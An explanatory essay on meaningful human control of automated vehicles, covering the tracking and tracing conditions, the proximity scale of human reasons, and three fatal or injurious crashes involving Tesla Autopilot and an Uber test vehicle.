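# Meaningful human control of automated vehicles and the exclusion of human agents

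## What meaningful human control requires

Meaningful human control is a standard for judging whether people still govern an automated machine and answer for what it does when nobody is operating it from moment to moment. The phrase comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. Philosophers and traffic engineers, many of them at Delft University of Technology, have since applied it to automated road vehicles. Roughly, a vehicle meets the standard if it responds to the considerations that matter to the people concerned, and if at least one person is in a position to answer for how it drives.

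The difficulty arises in everyday driving, such as when an automated car comes up behind a cyclist riding at half its speed. Solid double yellow lines forbid crossing into the opposite lane, but that lane is empty and the passenger has a meeting to get to. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) put this case to 18 experts on automated vehicles in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*. The case is based on a filmed drive, described by Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues (2026) in *CARE-Drive*, in which a Tesla running the company's Full Self-Driving Beta software stayed behind the cyclist for a long stretch.

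The people involved want different things from the car. In a simulation of a similar case in *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025), the driver wants to arrive quickly, the cyclist wants to be safe and comfortable, and the policymaker wants cars to keep to their lane. The Tesla's behaviour suited the policymaker but delayed the driver. It probably did not suit the cyclist either, since cyclists become uneasy when a car stays close behind them for long. Whether such a car is under human control, and under whose, depends on what control means when software steers.

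### Origins in the weapons debate

*Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) traces the term "meaningful human control" to the political debate on autonomous weapons and to a 2013 publication by Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons regulation. The principle was that humans, not computers and their algorithms, should stay in control of decisions to use lethal force, and so stay morally responsible for them. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) lists the objections to autonomous weapons that the principle brought together. Critics doubted that robots could tell combatants from civilians or judge whether an attack was proportionate. Some thought it wrong to let a machine decide over life and death, however good the machine. Others feared that it would be hard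 or impossible to hold anyone responsible for a war crime or a fatal accident.

The worry about responsibility predates the weapons campaign. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that fair blame requires some ability to predict and control the outcome, and that people who build and use learning machines can lose that ability. Robert Sparrow raised the same concern about autonomous weapons in 2007. The result is called a responsibility gap, though authors differ on how strong a claim that is. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues, 2022) describes situations in which something bad happens and it is unclear who should have prevented it or who is responsible. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) defines a gap as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible at all. An inquiry might resolve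 the first kind of case but not the second. The term is best kept for the stronger sense, in which harm has occurred and no human agent can fairly be held responsible.

Santoni de Sio and colleagues cite several philosophers who deny that artificial intelligence creates such gaps, or that the gaps are new or important. They themselves disagree, on broader grounds than Matthias had. In their view, learning is only one source of gaps, and opaque software and the large number of people and organisations involved in a complex system can also produce them. A gap in blame is only one of several kinds.

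By the mid-2010s, many states and scholars had endorsed meaningful human control, but nobody had a detailed account of what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set out to develop one that engineers could design for.

### Why a person in the loop is not enough

To preserve control, military practice commonly requires only that a human be somewhere in the process, or "in the loop". *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* (2023) explains that critics found this requirement too loose because the operator knows only what the system displays, has little time to decide, and tends to go along with whatever the machine proposes. Giving people more time and information would help, but militaries automate because people are too slow to process all the information. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025) makes a similar point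 about supervisors of systems that work at a pace and scale far beyond human capabilities.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that a person may be able to influence one part of a process but not another part that matters more morally. They borrow the example of an operator whose whole task is to push a button by reflex when a light goes on. Even real causal influence is not enough if the person cannot react properly under the circumstances or misunderstands what the machine can do. They also warn against solving the problem by simply naming someone as responsible. Some legal liability requires very little control, but criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. A state that assigns responsibility to a person without ensuring that they have these things treats them unfairly and may not win its case in court.

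All of this also applies to drivers. One expert whom Suryana and colleagues interviewed warned that attention naturally declines when people passively supervise a machine, and that designs that rely on constant alertness are therefore hazardous.

### A theory of responsibility, extended to machines

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven looked for a better notion of control in the philosophy of free will. They start from compatibilism, the view that people can be responsible for what they do even if their actions have ordinary causes. Compatibilists can ask what sort of causal process leads to an action, and a machine may be part of that process. If responsibility instead depended on a special human power outside the causal order, no one would be responsible for any decision passed to a machine.

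They adapt John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's 1998 theory, which holds that a person is responsible for an action only if she has "guidance control" over it. First, the mechanism that produces the action must respond to reasons, meaning that in a good range of circumstances, a strong reason to act otherwise would lead the person to do so. An agoraphobic may see someone in need across the street and know he ought to help, yet be unable to leave the house. His mechanism fails this test. Second, the mechanism must be the person's own, in the sense that she has taken responsibility for it. Someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin is still responsible for the result. A victim of brainwashing, by contrast, may respond to reasons very well, but the reasons are someone else's.

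Fischer and Ravizza's theory was about the workings of a single human mind. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend it by counting an automated system as part of the mechanism through which people act in the world. Responsiveness to reasons becomes the tracking condition, and ownership becomes the tracing condition. Meaningful human control requires both. The extension is the boldest step in the account because a car's software, unlike a mind, serves many people at once, and they may disagree.

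### Tracking

A system satisfies the tracking condition if its behaviour responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant human agents. A human agent is a person or human institution whose reasons may bear on the system, such as a driver, cyclist, designer, ministry or parliament. A reason is a consideration that counts for an action or explains it, such as an intention to brake, a travel plan, a traffic law or a social norm. Suryana and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for considerations that justify an action and not for those that only motivate it. For example, the passenger's meeting motivates overtaking, but it may not justify crossing a double line.

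Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven base their account of what it means to respond on Robert Nozick's view that knowledge requires a belief that would have been different had the facts been different. They illustrate it with an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies perfectly but was in fact detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A system under meaningful human control must track the morally relevant facts around it, which the car that mistook a white truck for a piece of sky in a fatal 2016 crash failed to do. It must also track the relevant people's reasons, adjusting what it does when those reasons change.

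A single good decision is therefore weak evidence that a car responds to human reasons. Suppose the car was right to stay behind the cyclist. If it would have stayed there whatever the cyclist or the driver had at stake, their reasons played no part in the decision. Testing for this requires varying the reasons and seeing whether the driving changes with them. Suryana and colleagues run a test of this sort on vision-language models, which take in images and text and could recommend manoeuvres to a car. They compare a model's decisions with and without a written list of human reasons in its instructions. The list shifted the decisions towards what experts recommended, though the models were more sensitive to some circumstances than to others. This is evidence that the models respond to a text about reasons, but it does not establish that they would respond to an actual cyclist.

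Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to track "relevant" reasons, but specify only that these must be the reasons of human beings. They accept that a system can therefore be under meaningful human control without always responding to its operator, so long as it sufficiently tracks the relevant reasons of others, such as its designers or the legislature. It also follows that control does not guarantee good conduct. They imagine a commander who carries out an unlawful attack by knowingly using a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war. They judge that the weapon satisfies both conditions, regardless of the reasons of the people under attack, because it does what the commander deliberately wants and the commander is plainly culpable.

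For cars, their proposal is much less permissive. An automated vehicle should be able to follow all the traffic rules set by public authorities, and sometimes unwritten conventions too, though possibly not an individual driver's own interpretation of them. The Tesla behind the cyclist was doing well by that standard, but Suryana and colleagues report that a clear majority of experts would have the car overtake despite the prohibition. Both sides can fully accept the tracking condition, since they disagree about which reasons are relevant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concede that this is a moral question the condition alone does not settle.

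### Tracing

The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in the design or use of the system understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for the system's behaviour.

The name "tracing" comes from a familiar argument in moral philosophy. A drunk driver who causes an accident may have been incapable of driving properly at that moment, but responsibility traces back to the earlier decision to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven trace responsibility across several people. An airline pilot ought to check before take-off that the cockpit systems will let her do her duty in an emergency. She cannot inspect everything, so she relies on engineers, mechanics and inspectors. If she has done her checks and the aircraft still fails, responsibility may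 trace back to them. Designers also have a duty to users not to make such checks impossible or unduly hard.

Tracing can therefore help prevent crashes as well as identify who is responsible for them. Someone who understands the system and knows they will be held responsible for its failures has both the means and the motive to prevent them.

### How the conditions come apart

A system can satisfy tracking while nobody satisfies tracing. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, describe how tracing fails in a dual-mode vehicle, which either a person or software can drive. The manufacturer knows the limits of the software, and perhaps of its human users, but shifts all responsibility onto drivers through the terms and conditions. The driver knows that she is responsible but badly overestimates what the car can do, or how fast she could take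 over. Even if the car has so far driven exactly as she, other road users and the law would wish, and so satisfies tracking on those roads, nobody both understands the car accurately and feels answerable for it. Nobody will therefore be ready when it meets a situation it cannot handle.

Tracing can also hold when tracking fails. An engineer might program a car never to cross a solid line, understand precisely how it will behave behind a slow cyclist, and accept that she will have to answer for it. Tracing then holds, but tracking fails if the cyclist's discomfort is a relevant reason in that situation and no amount of it would change the car's behaviour.

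### Systems with many controllers

In this literature, "the system" is much larger than the car. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio include the people, the vehicles, the road environment and the legal and political institutions around them. Signs, traffic lights and rules are also part of the system, and they reflect the intentions of the people who designed and enacted them. A car that stops at a red light is therefore responding to a human plan, even with nobody at the wheel.

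The road traffic conventions of 1949 and 1968, as Santoni de Sio and colleagues read them, define control more narrowly, as a single operator's power to steer the vehicle directly. Meaningful human control allows several agents to have control at the same time, including some who never come near the car. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio order these agents' reasons by how closely they influence the system's behaviour. A wider system also offers more places to intervene. If a vehicle cannot deal safely with pedestrians and cyclists, engineers may improve the software, or a road authority may keep them apart by giving automated vehicles a separate lane. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count the lane as a way to maintain meaningful human control. More automation therefore need not mean less control, provided that the vehicle responds to somebody's relevant reasons and that somebody can answer for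 its behaviour.

The driver's share depends on how much of the driving the machine takes over. The usual yardstick is the scale of the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE), which runs from level 0 to level 5:

| SAE level | What the software does | What the person in the driver's seat must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No sustained driving | Drive |
| 1–2 | Assists with steering, speed or both | Supervise constantly and intervene as needed; still counts as the driver |
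| 3 | Drives under set conditions | Take over when the system requests it |
| 4 | Drives under set conditions, with no need of a human fallback | Nothing while those conditions hold |
| 5 | Drives everywhere | Nothing |

The SAE levels describe how the driver and the automated system share the driving task, but they do not measure meaningful human control. A level 2 car might fail both the tracking and tracing conditions even though its driver is in the loop by definition, while a level 4 shuttle on a well-chosen route, with a trained and accountable operator, could satisfy them. Tracing is especially difficult at levels 2 and 3, because safety still depends on a person who has little to do most of the time.

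### Two kinds of exclusion

A human agent can be excluded in two ways, one for each condition. One is exclusion from tracking, in which the agent's relevant reasons make no difference to what the system does. The cyclist is excluded in this way if the car would follow her at the same distance, for just as long, however much it distressed her. She is not excluded if the car takes her discomfort into account but stays behind her because an oncoming lorry makes overtaking dangerous. Ignoring an agent's wish is not always exclusion either, since a driver with a private theory of right of way is not entitled to have the car adopt it.

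The other kind of exclusion is from responsibility. It occurs when an agent who should answer for the system's behaviour does not, or is not in a position to. A manufacturer, for example, may disclaim responsibility in the small print. A driver who has never understood what her car can do is not in a position to answer for its behaviour, even if the law holds her responsible.

A person can suffer either kind of exclusion without the other. Nobody expects the cyclist to answer for how the car drives, so she can be excluded only if it fails to respond to her needs. The driver may find that the car responds well to her preferences and still understand it too poorly to be fairly blamed when it crashes. The two kinds therefore need different remedies. Changing the software so that the car gives cyclists more room will not teach the driver about its limits. Training might, but it will not change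 how much room the car gives.

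## Whose reasons count: the proximity scale

The driver, the cyclist and the policymaker each have a reason that bears on how the car behaves, but the tracking condition requires only that the car respond to the "relevant" ones. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio think this is too vague to guide design, because engineers may pick reasons arbitrarily and so make morally questionable choices about whose wishes the car follows. They accept that every design involves normative decisions and that people will disagree about them, but they want a common framework in which to place different people's reasons. They also treat tracking and tracing as criteria that a system can meet to varying degrees, so that engineers can compare designs.

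### Michon's levels of driving

They start from a model that traffic engineers already used. In 1985 the psychologist John Michon divided driving into three levels. At the strategic level the driver plans the journey, including the destination and route. At the tactical level she carries out manoeuvres, such as overtaking or turning at a junction. At the operational level she steers, brakes and changes gear. Each level constrains the one below. For example, she takes the next exit because she is going home, and she steers right because she is taking the exit.

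Mecacci and Santoni de Sio use this to define control. A vehicle is under an agent's control to the extent that it responds to the agent's plans, manoeuvres or operations, and the agent loses control once the vehicle responds to none of them. The definition suits partly automated cars, in which software takes over manoeuvres and operations while the driver still makes the plans.

They object that the definition is too easy to satisfy. Someone who types in an address and falls asleep would still be in control, since the car is carrying out her plan. Yet she neither understands nor governs the processes that turn the plan into driving, and the car may do things she would never have chosen. The definition also fits software as readily as people. A driving system has operational control of a car whenever the car does what the software commands, and Michon's model doesn't distinguish software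 from human controllers, who alone can bear responsibility. As a standard for automated cars, the definition could therefore permit both unsafe designs and responsibility gaps. It also mostly concerns one driver's reasoning, so it leaves out a ministry that forbids overtaking.

### From a turn of the wheel to the law

They take the missing pieces from the philosophy of action, which studies how reasons explain what people do. In 1957, Elizabeth Anscombe distinguished between opening a door intentionally, entering a flat with the intention of stealing, and intending to go to the cinema tonight without having done anything about it yet. These intentions lie at different distances from the action. Anscombe also held that people cite intentions to make sense of behaviour, which is different from finding its physical cause.

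Michael Bratman added plans, which help people coordinate their activities over time and with one another. Alfred Mele later called intentions about what to do now proximal and intentions about what to do later distal. Distal intentions usually belong to larger plans. They resist reconsideration and tend to rule out inconsistent intentions. For example, someone who plans to be home by six has a reason not to intend a detour at half past five. Joseph Raz went beyond the individual's own plans and argued that rules and norms are reasons too, because they structure people's nearer intentions much as plans do.

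One piece of behaviour can therefore have many true explanations, nested inside one another. A car steers right because the driver wants to leave the motorway, because she wants to go home, because she wants an early night, and because she wants to do well at work the next day. Donald Davidson called this the "accordion effect".

These philosophers were explaining human actions, but Mecacci and Santoni de Sio use the same structure to relate human reasons to the behaviour of a system that includes machines. Their proximity scale orders reasons by how closely they influence that behaviour. The scale is continuous, and the rows below show points chosen for convenience.

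| Kind of reason | Example | Michon's level | Typical bearer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate intention | Steer right, brake | Operational | Driver |
| Intended manoeuvre | Overtake, take the exit | Tactical | Driver |
| Plan | Drive home safely | Strategic | Driver or passenger |
| Law, social norm or value | Stop and help after a crash | None | Government or society |

A reason is proximal if it comes shortly before the behaviour and is simple. An intention to brake usually can't be divided into smaller steps, whereas a plan to drive home, which is more distal, consists of dozens of turns and changes of speed. A reason's proximity depends only on its position relative to other reasons, so someone on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars away from a crater has a very proximal reason, even though the vehicle responds about 14 minutes later. People can also have a distal reason without any of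 the proximal reasons involved in carrying it out. For example, a train passenger intends to reach a certain place at a certain time but has no intentions about how the train brakes.

According to *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control*, a reason may influence behaviour without directly causing it, by explaining the behaviour and making it understandable. This is why people who never come near the car can share control of it.

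The scale is less exact than the word "proximity" suggests. A law that requires cars to stop at a red light is simpler and more tied to a particular moment than a driver's hope of doing well in her career, but it belongs further out on the scale because it constrains every driver's plans. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio rely on the idea that one reason can constrain another, but they do not explain how to weigh this against time and complexity when the three conflict.

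Later researchers have often divided the scale into separate steps. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception* (2024) distinguishes moral, strategic, tactical and operational reasons, and so do Suryana and colleagues. On this approach, a driver's tactical reason to change lanes smoothly is satisfied only if the car changes lanes in a way that she considers smooth. *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) used expert interviews to link the type of reason to how close the agent is to the driving. This supports the scale as a description of how experts sort reasons, but it does not show that a car should rank them in that order.

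### The driver's wish to arrive

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio apply the scale to the 2016 crash that killed the driver of a Tesla on Autopilot when the car hit a lorry its sensors had missed. Earlier discussions had concentrated on tracing. Whether the car met the tracking condition depends on which of the driver's reasons one considers.

Such a car responds well to its driver's immediate intentions. It steers right when a competent driver means to steer right, slows when she brakes, switches to automated driving when she asks, and gives back control when she touches the wheel or the pedals. If the driver in 2016 had braked in time, the car would have stopped.

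For an ordinary car that would be enough. But the driver of an automated car has handed over the job of turning his plans into movements of the wheel. The man in the Tesla had not touched the controls for a long time before the crash. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio take this to show that he meant to give up operating the car. He also meant to reach his destination safely. Given what the car could do, these two intentions conflicted, and the car was not designed to detect this.

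The system would have responded to the driver's every touch of the wheel, but it twice failed to track his wish to arrive safely. First, it did not detect that he was unable to intervene. When he ignored its warnings, a better system might have slowed down gradually and stopped in the emergency lane. Then, just before the impact, it did not detect the lorry. The result was a control gap, a situation in which neither the vehicle nor any human agent has the control that safe operation needs.

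The point about the lorry is the weaker half of this diagnosis. Nearly every driver wants to arrive alive, so by the same reasoning nearly every dangerous defect, even a worn brake pad, is a failure to track the driver's reasons, and calling it that adds little. The point about the inattentive driver is more useful because it identifies a design decision. The car depended on a person for its safety, and its designers had provided only warnings for when that person did not respond.

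*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that a system can track proximal reasons flawlessly while failing to track distal ones. A car may respond perfectly to reasons for slowing, merging and yielding, but not to the driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly.

Automation would have to improve before cars could respond to a driver's plans as reliably as today's cars respond to the brake pedal. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio therefore conclude that more automation can even increase meaningful human control, provided that engineers design it to respond better to the relevant human reasons. A more automated motorway pilot that drove more smoothly would still reduce that control if it made drivers even less attentive and coped no better with their inattention.

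Urban railways are a partial precedent. Calvert, Johnsen and George (2024), in *Designing automated vehicle and traffic systems towards meaningful human control*, report that Copenhagen has had automated metro trains since 2002. They know of no major accident on an automated metro in which the automation was the primary cause, though they add that systematic data are scarce. People keep control of these trains through separate tracks, platform doors and control rooms, an arrangement that is much less feasible on city streets.

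### Two rules for conflicting reasons

An engineer could use proximity to decide which reason a car obeys when reasons collide. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio give an example algorithm with two rules:

1. Respond to a proximal reason if and only if it does not conflict with a more distal one.
2. Respond to the most proximal reason that rule 1 allows.

The car does what the person at the controls wants from moment to moment, unless that conflicts with a reason further up the scale. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio describe this as a policy that favours safety over individual freedom and flexibility and puts society's rules first. Other algorithms could implement other policies, for instance by letting some proximal reasons override distal ones, which would give the user more control.

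The ranking is strict, so a distal reason always overrides a conflicting proximal one, even when the distal reason is slight and the proximal one is urgent. In the case of the car behind the cyclist, the car may not overtake because crossing the double line would break the law. This holds whether the driver is late for a meeting or for an operation, and however uneasy the cyclist becomes. Most of the experts who considered the case would reject that result.

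### Lucy and John

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio test the algorithm on two invented drivers who come upon the same wrecked car on a foggy night. Lucy is a little afraid of technology and drives herself home, although her car has an autopilot. The car lets her because no more distal reason conflicts with her choice. If a regulation had banned manual driving as unsafe, the car would have refused. Near a dark alley, the car beeps, cuts the engine and swerves gently around a wreck that she has not seen. Her immediate intention to drive straight on conflicts with her plan to get home safely, and the car follows the plan because it is more distal. Once past the wreck, she chooses to pull over and see what has happened.

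The autopilot is driving John home after he has worked late. His car steers slowly around a wreck and starts to pull over. He knows he ought to stop and help, but he does not feel like it, so he grabs the wheel and accelerates. The dashboard warns that an emergency procedure is about to begin. Then the steering wheel spins loose, the pedals stop working, and the car pulls off the road with its hazard lights on. A voice orders him to put on his safety vest, get out and help, while the car places an emergency call. The algorithm has overridden both John's intention to accelerate and his plan to go home, because the legal duty to rescue is more distal than either.

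In Lucy's story both reasons are hers, and she would presumably thank the car. In John's, a duty imposed by society for the sake of the crash victims overrides his wish to go home. John is not entirely excluded from tracking, since the car had been driving him home as he wished. But once the duty applies, his own reasons cannot change the outcome. Even if he had been taking a badly injured child to hospital, the two rules would still have stopped the car unless the duty itself made an exception.

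The ranking has an odder consequence when the competing reasons belong to different people. A pedestrian's wish to cross immediately is a proximal reason, and a driver's plan to be home by six is more distal. Taken literally, rule 1 puts the driver's plan first, and the car stops for the pedestrian only if a still more distal law or norm protects her. If she and the driver have equally immediate intentions, the rules do not determine whose to follow. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio offer the algorithm only as an illustration, so this does not refute them, but it does mean that a reason's distance from the behaviour is a poor guide to its importance.

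They consider a more practical objection themselves. To recognise reasons and notice conflicts between them, a car would need to understand meaning in a way that machines might not manage soon. They reply that people elsewhere in the system can supply the understanding, or that designers can build the right response into the technology beforehand. This reply works well when engineers can foresee the relevant reasons, such as the need to keep fast cars away from pedestrians. It helps less with John's car, which has to recognise a wreck, work out that someone may need help, and distinguish a driver who is shirking his duty from one who is fleeing danger.

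### What the ranking leaves open

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio claim that a vehicle under meaningful human control should respond to some distal reasons of its driver or owner, and to some distal reasons of other people in society, as reflected in moral and legal norms. They are not necessarily arguing for cars that force people to help crash victims. Which reasons a particular system should track remains a normative question, and they expect reasonable people and policymakers to disagree about it. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* points out that reasons that justify an action and reasons that merely motivate it occur at both ends of the scale, so a reason's place on the scale does not show which kind it is.

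The proximity scale only partly answers the worry about arbitrary choices. It does not make a policy that favours safety less arbitrary than one that favours the driver's freedom. It does, however, require engineers to state their policy as an ordering. A cyclists' association can object to a published ordering much more easily than to an unrecorded judgement about what was relevant.

### Putting pedestrians first

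Lucy and John are both drivers, and the crash victims count only through the law. Mecacci, Calvert and Santoni de Sio turn to city streets, where pedestrians and cyclists move less predictably than cars and are much easier to hurt. They start from three strategies that Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids had described for mixing automated and human traffic:

- Engineers can make automated cars imitate human drivers, who routinely bend the rules. Manufacturers would then be deciding which laws to break, without any democratic authority to do so.
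- Governments can make people behave more like machines, for example with speed limiters or with wearable devices that buzz careless pedestrians. This costs freedom and privacy, and it burdens people who had no say in whether automated cars came onto their roads.
- Engineers can hand difficult situations back to the driver, who may not be ready for them.

Each strategy takes control from somebody or gives it to somebody who cannot use it. Mecacci, Calvert and Santoni de Sio propose asking instead who should control which part of the system, and when. For a zebra crossing, they put pedestrians and other vulnerable road users at level 1, drivers and passengers at level 2, vehicle designers at level 3, and the road authority, along with society's laws and values, at level 4. The system should respond to the lowest level whose members respect the reasons of all the levels above.

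A pedestrian who crosses lawfully passes that test, so the cars stop for her. If a driver refuses to stop, the vehicle rejects his commands. A pedestrian who steps out to hold up traffic fails the test, and the people in the cars get priority. They may honk, steer carefully around him or leave the car to its programmed default, but they may not run him over, because his physical safety is protected at level 4 however he behaves.

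Under this rule, people's actions matter as well as their rank. The rule also no longer uses proximity to decide between pedestrians and drivers, who are about equally close to the system's behaviour. Mecacci, Calvert and Santoni de Sio state that they made a normative decision to rank pedestrians first, because pedestrians are more vulnerable and suffer more from any lack of control.

They argue that giving control to pedestrians does not take it from anyone else as long as people's interests and values are aligned. That is a large condition, and they discuss the objection that pedestrians always want slower cars, so drivers might never get their way. They answer that people value other things besides safety, and that a system could allow some speeding where it is less dangerous. This may be a sensible compromise, but the four-level rule cannot produce it, because it only ranks groups and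 gives no way to work out how much safety a given amount of freedom is worth.

Their treatment of responsibility raises a more serious problem. To satisfy tracing, they would have designers ensure that the system never responds to the reasons of anyone who lacks the capability, knowledge and awareness that a controller needs. They leave open how suitable pedestrians are for a major role in the chain of control, and suggest educating pedestrians to deal with automated traffic. Read strictly, the requirement would prevent the system from responding to the reasons of a six-year-old at the crossing, although society's rules would still keep cars from hitting her. A person's claim to have her reasons tracked should not depend on whether she is fit to be held responsible for the system.

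### Designers and governments

Calvert and colleagues extend the scale at its distal end. Their Integrated System Proximity framework explicitly adds designers and policymakers to the human agents, along with a layer for the vehicle and another for the infrastructure. These layers contain no agents, but they show where people can build their reasons into software, roads, signals and signs.

*Automated Vehicles*, a plain-language version by Calvert, Johnsen and George, gives some examples. If a car's sensors struggle in low light, its designers can limit it to driving itself in sufficient daylight, and a law can prohibit automated driving outside the conditions for which they designed it. Both measures serve the human reason of not hurting people. If double-parked cars block the lane and an automated car will not cross the solid line to get past, a traffic management centre can give it permission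 to cross that time. This case closely resembles that of the cyclist, but here a distal agent can make an exception to the rule to suit the circumstances, an option the two-rule algorithm lacks.

According to Calvert and colleagues, vehicle designers and governments, including regulators, have the most power to improve control from a distance. Both can make deliberate changes, such as software updates, regulations or training requirements. At the end of 2020, Tesla began allowing video games to be played on the central screen while the car was moving. The company maintained that the games were only for passengers, but nothing stopped drivers from playing. Late in 2021, the American road safety regulator opened an investigation covering more than half a million cars, and Tesla then locked the games while the car was in motion. Mercedes-Benz reported itself and recalled the affected cars after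 inadvertently letting its screens show television and internet content during driving.

Calvert and colleagues express the designer's task in a formula:

Reasons(ADCS) → Reasons(human) + *b*

ADCS stands for the automated driving control system. The arrow means that the reasons built into the system should resemble human reasons as closely as possible, and *b* is a safety buffer, such as extra time for the driver to take over or a request for confirmation. The formula can't be used for calculation because it includes no way to measure reasons. It also doesn't specify whose reasons belong on the right-hand side when people disagree. According to the paper, manufacturers do not yet aim at human reasons as a whole but optimise for narrower goals, such as specific functions and safety.

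They concede that their placement of some components on the scale is disputable, but they do not consider the exact location critical. That is reasonable for a map of who and what is involved, but location is critical for the two-rule algorithm, because moving one reason past another can reverse what the car does.

The map also gives cyclists and pedestrians no place of their own among its human agents, who range from society, through designers, policymakers and law enforcement, to drivers and passengers. They appear as traffic that the vehicle meets, and the vehicle's designers learn what happens to them through feedback from incidents, public pressure and regulation. Empirical work can be narrower still. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) acknowledges that control may be spread over government, regulators, manufacturers and the driver, but studies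 only the driver.

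## How people drop out of control: three crashes

Investigators reconstructing a crash have to work out what the driver and the software did, what the software's designers had planned for, and what people outside the car were doing. *Gaps in the control of automated vehicles on roads* (Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues, 2020) examines three well-publicised crashes and concludes that nobody had meaningful human control of the cars involved. It relies partly on preliminary reports and, for one crash, on police statements in the press, so some of its facts need correcting.

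### Florida, May 2016

On 7 May 2016 a Tesla Model S was heading east at 74 mph on a four-lane highway near Williston, Florida. Its driver had switched on Autopilot, Tesla's system for controlling speed and steering while the driver supervises. An oncoming lorry turned left across the road. The car went under the trailer, which sheared off its roof and killed the driver.

The system was working as designed when the car failed to brake. Calvert and colleagues record this in their summary of the facts, but they also attribute the failure to an impaired sensor. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents in the United States, found no mechanical failure. According to its report, *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), Tesla had not designed the system to recognise vehicles crossing the car's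 path. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, tested a Model S and a comparable Mercedes on a track, and neither responded effectively to crossing vehicles. It concluded that the Tesla's crash avoidance system had no defect. The technology of the time could not reliably handle crossing traffic, so the crash was not the freak error suggested by the popular story that the car mistook a white trailer for the sky.

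Calvert and colleagues list the driver's state as unknown. According to the car's data, Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip, and in that time it detected his hands on the wheel seven times, for a total of 25 seconds. The dashboard displayed seven warnings to hold the wheel, and a chime followed six of them. He seems to have touched the wheel each time before the second, louder chime. His last action was to set the cruise control to 74 mph, almost two minutes before impact. Given the layout of the road, he had up to 10.4 seconds to see the lorry.

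Mecacci and Santoni de Sio describe a driver who did not react to repeated warnings, and they suggest that the car could have slowed down and stopped, but the Tesla could already do something similar. If a driver ignored the whole sequence of warnings, it braked to a halt in its lane and switched on its hazard lights. The driver in Florida never triggered this because he responded just enough to reset the sequence. Tesla used force on the steering wheel as a proxy for attention, and the NTSB points out that a hand on the wheel is poor evidence of where a driver is looking.

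The NTSB gave the probable cause as the lorry driver's failure to give way, combined with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on the automation. It added that Autopilot's design had contributed by letting the car driver disengage for long periods and use the system in ways that Tesla warned against. According to the owner's manual, automatic steering was only for roads with entry and exit ramps, but the software let him use it on a highway with ordinary junctions. Calvert and colleagues leave the lorry driver out of their analysis because they define the system under assessment as the car and its driver.

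### Arizona, March 2018

The second crash killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test vehicle struck her as she walked her bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. An operator sat behind the wheel to supervise.

Calvert and colleagues, drawing on the NTSB's preliminary report, write that the software detected Herzberg six seconds before impact but classed her as an anomaly and ignored her. They say it determined 1.3 seconds before impact that the car needed to brake, but Uber had disabled emergency braking. They add that the operator braked less than a second before the collision.

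The NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives a different account. The software first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact and kept tracking her, but repeatedly reclassified her and never identified her as a pedestrian. The operator took hold of the wheel just before impact and braked only afterwards. Investigators also found that Uber had not designed the braking system to avoid an imminent collision, according to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019).

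Uber's engineers had given the software no way to recognise pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk, so Herzberg's wish to cross the road safely had almost no effect on what the car did. This is a clearer case of exclusion from tracking than anything in the Florida crash.

The NTSB gave the operator's inattention as the probable cause. In *The Detroit News*, Keith Laing quotes the board's finding that she was "visually distracted throughout her trip by her personal cellphone". The board also listed three shortcomings at Uber, and Roads & Bridges' *NTSB determines probable cause of Uber automated test vehicle crash in Arizona* (2019) reports that it blamed an "inadequate safety culture". Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle* reports that the board also criticised the conduct of Herzberg and the regulators. These are not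 findings of legal fault, which is outside the NTSB's remit.

### California, May 2018

In the third crash, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a parked police car in California, and the Tesla's driver suffered minor injuries. Calvert and colleagues had no official report on the crash. They list the driver's state, the driver's actions and the software's performance as unknown, and suggest, without confirmation, that the car may have followed unclear road markings.

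NHTSA later included this crash in an investigation of Autopilot that it opened in 2021, after a series of Teslas had crashed into emergency vehicles or the scenes around them. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States to add more controls against misuse of automatic steering. The recall supports the general worry about supervision, but it is not evidence of what this driver was doing. The California crash is therefore weak evidence of who had control, and the argument has to rely on the other two crashes.

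### Driver, designers and approval authorities

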